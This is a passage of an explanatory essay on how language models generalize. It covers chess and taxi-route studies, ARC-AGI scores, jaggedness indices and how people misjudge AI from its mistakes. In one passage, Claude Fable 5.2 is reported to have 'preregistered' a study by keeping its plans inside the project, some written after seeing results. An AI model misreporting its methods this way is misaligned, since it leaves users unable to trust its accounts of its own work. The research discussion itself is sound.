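Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, set out to measure performance at different distances from the training data without knowing what the data contained. They used three sets of 500 chess positions:

- *Familiar positions* had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
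- *Random-move positions* came from ten random legal moves by each side. None was in the database, but they still resembled the early part of a game.
- *Random-placement positions* had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The clearest result is how often they chose an illegal one:

| Model | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
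|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows list each move by its starting and ending squares, while the other two use standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues found the same overall pattern with both notations.

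They regard illegal moves as better evidence of weak generalization than poor moves. A good move may be harder to find in an unusual position, but the rules are the same in every position, so someone who knows how a bishop moves should still be able to move it legally there.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because random placement often leaves a king under attack. The side to move was in check in 54 percent of those positions, compared with 0.4 percent of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. In the random-placement set, between 57 and 97 percent of illegal moves, depending on the model, were made in positions with a check.

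Check explains nearly all of the trouble that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had with randomly placed pieces. It made illegal moves in 21.9 percent of these positions when it was in check and in about 0.9 percent when it was not. The weaker models also had trouble with random placement when they were not in check. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves when not in check rose from 32.7 percent in positions reached by random moves to 51.7 percent in positions with randomly placed pieces.

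Another auxiliary factor in Claude's score is the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Claude reached the limit on 200 of the 500 random-placement positions, usually because it wrote out its reasoning when asked only for a short answer in a fixed format. Leaving out the answers that were cut off lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72 percent to 54.3 percent, which is still far above its 2.2 percent on familiar positions.

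Pleiss and colleagues did not test people themselves, but they cite an experiment in which expert and novice players detected double checks with an error rate below 1 percent, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. That experiment did not vary how unusual the positions were. People may well make more illegal moves on a randomly arranged board, though probably not in half of all positions.

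The study also suggests that reasoning, in its current form, mainly amplifies memorization, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning improved play proportionally less in unfamiliar positions. But more reasoning also cut GPT-5's illegal moves from 65 to 12.4 percent in positions that almost certainly appeared in no training document, which is hard to explain by memorization.

The results show that these models, when answering with little reasoning, apply the fixed rules of chess much less reliably in unfamiliar positions. This is good evidence that they generalize weakly under those conditions. This evidence doesn't extend to reasoning models in general, because the only one tested with substantial reasoning was GPT-5, from August 2025.

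### Taxi routes and the map behind them

A system can also follow familiar patterns almost perfectly without learning what produces them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

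They tested the same possibility with street maps. They trained transformers only on turn-by-turn directions for trips between intersections in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks. Each model predicted a legal next turn in nearly every case. The first model usually found the shortest route between two points that were not paired in its training data.

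A model that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, provided the destination is the same. The researchers tested this on pairs of such routes. A model with a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, the shortest-route model 0.10 and the varied-route model 0.05.

The problem showed up in practice when the shortest-route model had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with other legal turns, the share of its trips that were valid fell from 99 percent to about two-thirds. The map they drew from the random-walk model's directions included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

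They found a similar failure in chatbots. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 on this test.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenged the conclusion about the random-walk model by examining its internal numbers. They searched for patterns that corresponded to intersections and streets. To test whether the model used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the one for a neighboring intersection. The model then usually chose the turn that was right for the neighboring intersection.

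| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections that could be identified reliably inside the model | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Street connections recovered from inside the model | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Success with frequent, deliberately unhelpful detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

So the random-walk model had a good map but sometimes represented its position incorrectly. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. On long trips, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the right intersection became weak, and the signal for a wrong one could exceed it. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, success with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

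Their reply holds for only one of the three models. The varied-route model was the same size as the random-walk model but was trained on a narrower kind of trip, and the researchers found little of the map inside it. So a model can be nearly perfect on the kind of case it was trained on and still lack the general structure behind it. Training on more varied cases can produce that structure, though the model may still not use it reliably.

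Keyon Vafa and others returned to the question in 2025 with *What has a foundation model found?*, which includes models trained on planetary orbits. A model might predict a planet's next position without having learned the law of gravity, so the test is whether its learning transfers to other tasks that depend on that law. Beckmann and colleagues cite the work as evidence that this kind of transfer has limits. The taxi and orbit models were not trained on general text, so they show what can go wrong in training but not how often it does in a chatbot.

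### Puzzles designed to resist memorization

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has not practiced. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

Critics have often cited low scores on these tests as a sign that models can't generalize. As Pleiss and colleagues mention, leading models scored below 1 percent on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, when it came out in March 2026. But the first and third versions are now poor examples of what models can't do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5 percent on the first version.

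ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid pairs with small interactive games without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July.

In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The standard harness is not tailored to any company's models, so Astra's score with it can be compared with the earlier scores. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

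The rise from 62.7 to 99.9 percent was therefore not progress over time, and comparing 99.9 with the 0.50 percent from March would mix an improvement in models with a change in software. The higher score still suggests that many of Astra's failures under the standard harness came from difficulty managing a long record of moves, not from an inability to work out the rules.

### Did developers train on similar tasks?

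A critic can accept all these improvements and still deny that the models generalize any better. On this view, developers saw which tasks the models failed and trained them on many similar ones, so the training data now covers more kinds of tasks.

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 plausibly argues that keeping the exact test questions secret no longer protects a benchmark, because developers who know what kind of task it contains can create large amounts of similar practice material. A benchmark that doesn't change unpredictably therefore becomes fairly easy to improve on.

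In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala collected failures by models from around late 2024 and early 2025. For one, he gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved a piece into an occupied square, and the others made diagonal moves, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver found a solution in 15.

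Sotala has no doubt that training on such puzzles would fix the problem, but he thinks the models should not need it. He argues that if all their other training doesn't carry over to tasks a schoolchild could do, it is unlikely to prepare them for truly new situations, and no one can train a model in advance for every one of those. For the same reason, he says that later success on his examples would give him no evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

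He is nearly right that success on his published examples is no evidence of generalization. A model that had practiced them would succeed, and so would one that generalized well, so success hardly distinguishes the two. But continued failure would surely be further evidence against the models, so by Bayes' rule success must be at least slight evidence in their favor, unless developers were certain to train on the examples.

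His argument about needing new training is stronger, and it resembles Sutskever's complaint that models generalize much worse than people. But it depends on the models lacking the ability. When Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general and then gave it the same puzzle, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. It already had a suitable method but had failed to choose it without being prompted. That is still a weakness, since a person with a new problem has no one to prompt them, but a better choice of method might fix it without training on sliding puzzles.

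People also benefit from relevant experience. shash42 points out that evolution has prepared us well for changes in our physical environment, and a child who slides pieces around a board has handled objects for years. A model that needs extra practice with this puzzle may lack experience the child already has. But Sotala's models had read far more about puzzles than any child.

Even if the coverage objection is right, it counts only against wide generalization. A model that solves a new game after practicing on similar ones has still generalized narrowly, because it did not recall the answer.

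To separate coverage from wider generalization, researchers need to know how far the benefit of practice extends. The cleanest experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practiced a certain type of task. If the practiced copy also does better on quite different types, it has learned something general, but if it improves only on the practiced type, coverage is the better explanation. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3 improved on new questions from the benchmark it had practiced but not on separate detective puzzles, which fits the coverage explanation.

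GPT-4 did much worse on block puzzles when Kambhampati renamed the terms in them. Outsiders can run a similar test, but developers could since have trained their models on the published versions, so each new test should use new words. It should also change the rules of movement, since a model could otherwise learn to translate the new words back into the original terms.

The tester should run the ordinary and disguised versions with the same number of blocks and the same limit on reasoning, and check that the new rules don't make the shortest solutions longer. If accuracy is about equal on the ordinary and disguised versions, the model is not relying on familiar wording. If accuracy is also about equal under the new rules, practice on the usual puzzle is a poor explanation for the model's performance. A sharp drop only under the new rules would suggest that the model had learned one puzzle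 well rather than planning in general.

ARC-AGI scores can't settle whether models generalize weakly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero and rose quickly after its release, as we would expect if developers trained on similar games. But if a test's designers pick tasks that current models fail, the first scores will be low however well those models generalize, and later scores may rise because models have become more capable overall.

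It would be more informative to give two models a new kind of test, written after both have finished training and without choosing tasks based on what either model fails. Suppose the newer model is far better on ARC-AGI-3. If its lead almost disappears on the new test, the lead on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from practice on similar games. If it keeps most of its lead on several unrelated tests of this kind, such practice can't be the main reason for its success.

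## Measuring and explaining uneven capabilities

When a model has taken several unrelated tests, people who argue about it tend to quote only the score that supports their side, such as the olympiad for defenders or the repair shop for critics. A *capability profile* puts all the scores on a common scale, so a reader can see how strong the model is overall and how much its strength varies. Choosing that scale is difficult because it isn't obvious whether 13 points out of 15 on a mathematics exam is better or worse than 41 percent on a set of visual puzzles.

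### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

A team at Google DeepMind proposed using human performance as the scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn each score into a distance from the human average, measured in human standard deviations:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the average human score and *σ* is the standard deviation of the human scores. They then cap *z*, for example at 3 and −3, so that one task at which a model is vastly better than people doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their mean:

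*J* = √( Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N* )

The worked example uses two tasks, AIME 2025 and the original ARC-AGI test. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest whose contestants averaged 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z* is 6.96 / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI, people averaged 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 percent, so its *z* is −1.02. The mean of the two *z* values is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from it, so the index is 1.50.

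| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

By these figures, Gemini 3 Pro is stronger and less uneven than its predecessor, because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics. The DeepMind team offers this only as an illustration. It is very weak evidence about Gemini, because with two tasks the index is just half the gap between the two scores.

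The choice of tasks can change the index greatly. Adding nine more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99 would lower its index from 1.50 to 0.87 without any change in the model.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. AIME contestants are unusually good at mathematics, while the ARC-AGI figures come from a more general group. Most adults would solve hardly any AIME problems, so if they were the baseline, the mathematics score would almost certainly reach the cap of 3. The index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be about 2.0.

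An index of zero means that a system is equally far above or below people at everything, so a low index doesn't show that the system is good. On these two tests, a program that got every question wrong would score −1.78 and −2.82, for an index of 0.52, which makes it smoother by this measure than Gemini 3 Pro. A program with perfect scores would have an index of 0.47 instead of zero, because a perfect score is further above people's scores on one test than on the other. The index should therefore be reported with the mean, and preferably with the whole profile.

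Even a full profile can hide unevenness within a task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if its errors are local and hard to predict. Two models that both score 90 percent on a mathematics test are not equally useful if one fails only at geometry and the other fails unpredictably.

### Two broader profiles

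*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assigns up to ten points to each of ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. A total of 100 would mean a system matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
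| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't show that it got full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the average of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 5.7 points, and their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1. GPT-5 was much stronger and slightly more uneven, whereas in DeepMind's example the newer model was less uneven, though the two methods aren't directly comparable. Each score is capped at ten points, so a system far better than an educated adult at mathematics gets no extra credit, and its strongest abilities look weaker than they are.

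Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to measure abilities more directly in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They compared the problem to judging a high jumper. It is more useful to know that an athlete can clear two meters than that she cleared 85 percent of her attempts, since the percentage depends on how high the bar was. To measure the difficulty of 19,535 test questions, they had two language models rate how much of each ability each question demanded, from 0 to 5. They then estimated each system's level of each ability from its right and wrong answers.

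The six systems tested, from Google and OpenAI, had similarly shaped profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of objects that are out of sight). Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning, with an estimate of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory and language ranked high for nearly every activity, so most of these systems were strong in some of the abilities ordinary office work needs and weak in others.

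The similar pattern across the six systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Prunty and colleagues say that a level-4 demand on one ability isn't necessarily as hard as a level-4 demand on another, and they tested no people on the questions. If they happened to set stricter levels for object permanence than for factual knowledge, all six systems would look weak at object permanence. Comparing two systems on the same ability is safer. The questions also rarely required object permanence without other abilities, so it is hard to measure separately.

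The estimates depend on an assumption about how abilities combine, too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system exceeds a task's demand for factual knowledge by 3 units and falls short of its demand for planning by 2. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, we might take the average, 0.5, as the log-odds of success, which is a probability of about 62 percent. Prunty and colleagues instead use a formula that gives more weight to the weakest ability:

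log-odds = −log( (*e*⁻³ + *e*²) / 2 ) ≈ −1.31

That is a probability of about 21 percent. If real tasks work this way, a failure is mostly evidence about the weakest ability the task needed. The researchers picked the formula because it worked best on simulated systems, and they leave open whether real tasks follow it.

### A common factor across tests

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even though each model's abilities are uneven. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and found that a single number for each model accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. For people, the share is usually 40 to 60 percent.

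These percentages are easier to understand as correlations. If every pair of five tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest share that one number can explain is (1 + 4*r*) / 5. A share of 90 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.875, and 40 to 60 percent to correlations between 0.25 and 0.5.

Larger studies also found a strong common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a common factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation across 83 models and six areas of creativity, so the pattern isn't confined to mathematics and code.

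Differences in model size may partly explain why scores on different tests are correlated. A larger model trained on more text is better at almost everything, so any sample that mixes small and large models will show high correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found several factors, the largest of which had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) warns that the analogy with human intelligence testing is mathematical, not cognitive. A common factor doesn't show that a single mechanism inside the models accounts for their performance on all the tests.

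The common factor may also reflect the choice of tests. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that tests cover only problems with clear answers, so repeatedly finding a common factor among them shows only what those problems share. The creativity results weaken this objection somewhat, but a creativity benchmark still needs a scoring rule, and nobody has one for questions such as how to live a good life.

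A strong common factor describes how models differ from one another, so it is compatible with jaggedness, which is variation in a model's performance across tasks. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 percent on a vocabulary test and 10, 20 and 30 percent on a planning test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single number per model accounts for both, yet every model scores far lower on planning than on vocabulary.

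If scores on different tests correlate at 0.875, a model that is two standard deviations above the average model on one test should be about 1.75 above it on another, give or take 0.5. One wrong answer about a car wash hardly changes that estimate, so a critic who wants to know how a model ranks against others should look at its broad record. But that record can't guarantee that the model will get the car wash question right, because all the strong models may share that weakness.

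### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

The cause of a gap in a commercial chatbot's abilities is hard to find because the training data is secret and enormous. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a model on data he had generated himself, so he knew exactly what the data contained.

The task was the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia invented a language with 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for the end of a solution. Each sentence gives the starting board in 16 tokens, then lists the tiles to move. He chose a million starting boards at random, solved them with an ordinary program, and trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in the solutions.

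He then tested the model on 3,000 random boards that weren't in the training data. It made the same moves as the program on 2,996 of them. It found a different solution on two of the other four and failed on the remaining two.

Memorizing boards can't explain this, so the strict memorization claim is false for this model. The model had trained on only one in ten million of the 16!/2 (about 10.5 trillion) possible boards.

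Bhatia next gave the model a board that needed only one move. The model made a few moves, then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the end token. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent, so checking its confidence would not have warned a user.

The starting boards explain this. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. With a million random boards, there is about a 72 percent chance that the training data had none that close.

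Yet every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end. The model had learned to predict that last move a million times, but always after a long list of earlier moves. So it could finish a puzzle correctly and still fail when the same position was the starting board. It lacked a rule that depends only on where the tiles are.

This is an unusually clear example of weak generalization. The model's method worked on trillions of new boards but failed on a small group that a six-year-old could solve. A tester who tried only random boards would have missed the gap, while one who tried only the one-move board would have concluded that the model couldn't play. However, the model learned only this puzzle, so the result shows how such gaps can arise but not how many of a chatbot's failures arise this way.

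### Proposed causes

**Uneven data** caused the gap in Bhatia's model, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes it as the main cause of such gaps in large models. They argue that people's writing records the results of thinking but much less of the process, such as noticing that a plan isn't working and changing it. Abilities that leave few traces in the data, and that few benchmarks measure, should therefore stay weak.

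When asked for a web application to practice three chess endgames, three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces. But they often filled the board with impossible positions, even though the code already included a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer would have struggled to build the board but would probably have noticed that the endgames didn't work.

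Mineault and colleagues also compared the length of tasks a system completes 80 percent of the time with the length of those it completes half the time. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute, the ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. For people, it is about 0.04, because those who get through the early part of a task tend to keep going. For models, it has stayed near 0.2 since GPT-4, while the length of the tasks they complete half the time has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The researchers infer that models now make fewer mistakes per step but are no better at recovering from them. That is plausible, but the ratio also depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

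Mineault and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit every result. They list social reasoning among the neglected abilities, but Prunty and colleagues found it among the strongest, possibly because written tests of social reasoning resemble the training data too closely. Mineault and colleagues support their thesis with surveys, but they haven't yet trained a model on the missing data to see whether the gaps close.

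Weakness in one skill can also cause errors in another that depends on it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network that had to predict the next board in a sequence, which required adding up numbers on the current one. The network learned addition unevenly, which explained some but not all of its wrong predictions.

Andrej Karpathy attributes uneven capabilities to **training on checkable answers**. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes his rule: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, and a program can't check whether writing is good or advice is sound. As an example, Karpathy says OpenAI's free voice mode stumbles over silly questions while its paid coding system reorganizes a large program in an hour.

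The rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits this explanation well. His example is less helpful, because the voice mode ran on an older model, and a difference between two models isn't unevenness within one. Progress is also easier to see where answers are checkable, so some of the apparent lag in writing may come from poor measurement. GPT-4's profile was already very uneven in 2023, before developers greatly expanded this type of training. Checkable rewards may have made the strongest capabilities stronger still, but they can't have created all the unevenness. The DeepMind team suggests only that such training may increase jaggedness, and that developers could test this by measuring the index before and after it.

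**Input format** explains some gaps. Models receive "strawberry" as tokens rather than individual letters. GPT-5 gained as many points over GPT-4 in auditory processing as in mathematics. But in the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, changing the notation didn't change the overall pattern, so format wasn't the main problem there.

Judging models by human standards affects which of their failures look strange, though it doesn't cause the failures. The DeepMind team calls jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". Individual people also have uneven abilities, so the index compares a model with the average of many people. A system with the same strengths and weaknesses as that average would count as smooth. Bhatia's model looks jagged if we rank boards by the number of moves they need, but its results look regular if we rank them by how often similar starting boards appeared in training.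 It solves the common ones and fails on the rare ones. The second ranking makes the failures easier to predict, though the model still can't solve a board that is one move from the end.

### Where Claude Fable 5.2 fell short

By November 2026 the gaps were harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick reports on several projects he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He thinks Fable is "almost" there and calls it "Jagged AGI".

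Mollick had used the same phrase in April 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. He wrote that those models were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to tell which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025). He now says the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a game console from a single prompt. Mollick could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the keyboard's software and wrote six games that worked on the first try. When he asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors, but he rejected the first version as accurate but joyless and the second as childish. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of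 poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after being told about it.

Fable's research paper had similar faults. Fable chose a question about business registration fees, found the data and estimated that registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick considers the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the methods in advance, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

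Both leading explanations fit these gaps. No program can check whether a website is joyless, so Karpathy's account predicts slower progress there. Mineault and colleagues saw the same failure to notice one's own faults in the chess application. The preregistration is different, because anyone can check whether a plan is public and when its author wrote it. Mollick isn't sure whether some of the website's problems came from Fable's taste or from his own vague instructions.

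These faults are fairly limited evidence about Fable's judgment on long projects, since one person chose the tasks and ran most of them once. None of the faults suggests that Fable was reciting stored text. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. Mollick also didn't give the same instructions to human experts. When he told Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month, it produced a plausible plan and estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 percent. He stopped the project before it could start trading, and said he would have had questions for a person who promised the same thing.

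## How people misjudge AI systems from their mistakes

Mollick found Fable's weak points by giving it several long projects. Most people judge an AI system on much less evidence, often a single wrong answer to a question a child could get right. They apply a rule that works well for judging people.

### Why a failure on an easy task persuades

People who can't solve an easy problem usually can't solve harder ones of the same kind. A teacher who sees a student get 7 × 8 wrong can guess that the student will struggle with algebra. The teacher learns much less from a mistake in algebra, because good students make those too.

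Suppose, with invented figures, that a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the student is strong after the teacher sees one result:

| Result | How often strong students get it | How often weak students get it | Chance the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 90% | 36% |
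| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 10% | 83% |

Failing an easy problem and solving a hard one are the most informative results, but only if the test-taker finds the same problems easy and hard as people do. Suppose a strong AI system fails 20 percent of problems and a weak one fails 50 percent, regardless of how hard people find them. Any failure then lowers the chance that the system is strong from 50 to 29 percent. An observer who used the table for students would lower it to 6 percent after a failure on an easy problem.

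In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this mistake human projection and test whether people make it. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, and gave them to adults online to measure how hard each one was for people. The adults got 67 percent right and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent. But ChatGPT failed about 20 percent of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. Many of the problems were not available online, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have recalled those answers.

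The researchers then paid 911 people to try some problems themselves and predict how likely ChatGPT was to solve each one. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, while the second group expected a person to solve about 85 and 30 percent. People therefore allowed for some difference between ChatGPT and a person, but they still overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

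To see how people learn from a mistake, the researchers asked them to predict how well ChatGPT would do on one problem, showed them its answer to a different one, and asked for the prediction again. A wrong answer lowered predictions more if people found the failed problem easy, but only by about 5 percentage points more than if they found it hard, judging by the study's estimates.

A second experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks from answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are good answers to other questions. When users asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where to install the seat and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helped, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

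The researchers showed 905 parents and prospective parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. Half of the participants saw understandable mistakes, while the others saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Among those who had seen the understandable mistakes, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is better evidence.

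Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users found most of Dewey's answers very useful, so its strange mistakes were a poor guide to its quality. But they don't call human projection an error in general. How hard a task is for people is a natural starting point for someone who knows little about a system, and using it may even help people learn faster than judging every kind of task separately. Projection does harm when the system's failures follow a different pattern from people's.

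### Inferring too much from a hard success

The same rule leads people to expect too much of a system that has done something difficult. We can safely assume that a person who can solve olympiad problems can also do school arithmetic, but we can't assume the same of an AI system. The model that could solve trillions of scrambled 15 puzzles couldn't solve one that needed a single move.

In the prediction experiment, successes misled people more than failures did. A correct answer to a hard problem raised predictions by about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one, while the gap for failures was 5 points. This may be partly because people were always making predictions about a hard problem, so a hard success seemed more relevant. Many people also had very high expectations from the start. In the first set of predictions about ChatGPT, 43 percent gave it a 100 percent chance of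 answering correctly.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether such expectations lead people to give an AI system the wrong work. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either an AI or a random person, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each kind. At the end, participants assigned ten more problems of each kind.

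The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI, for an average of 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the AI would not settle on this division, because after seeing the AI beat people at the high-school problems, they would conclude that it was more able in general and so better at the grade-school ones too.

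For one group, the researchers called the AI "Morgan", gave it a humanlike logo and made its sample answers appear as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34 percent of participants gave everything to the AI, compared with 15 percent in a group that saw the same AI presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 73 percent in the black box group.

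These figures come from only 117 people. An earlier run with 309 people also found that fewer gave everything to the black box, but the best choice was no more common, apparently because many misjudged which problems people found hard. The researchers picked success rates that would make overuse likely, so 34 percent isn't an estimate of how common overuse is elsewhere. Overuse lost fairly few correct answers here, since giving everything to the AI still produced 13.2 on average, while never using it would have produced only 10.1.

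Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize across a much wider range of questions. They use the term *human generalization function* for how people go from what they have seen a model do to what they expect it to do elsewhere. They collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, economics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and estimated again.

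People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. They saw no connection, for example, between knowing about a television comedy and doing arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used these for much of the survey.

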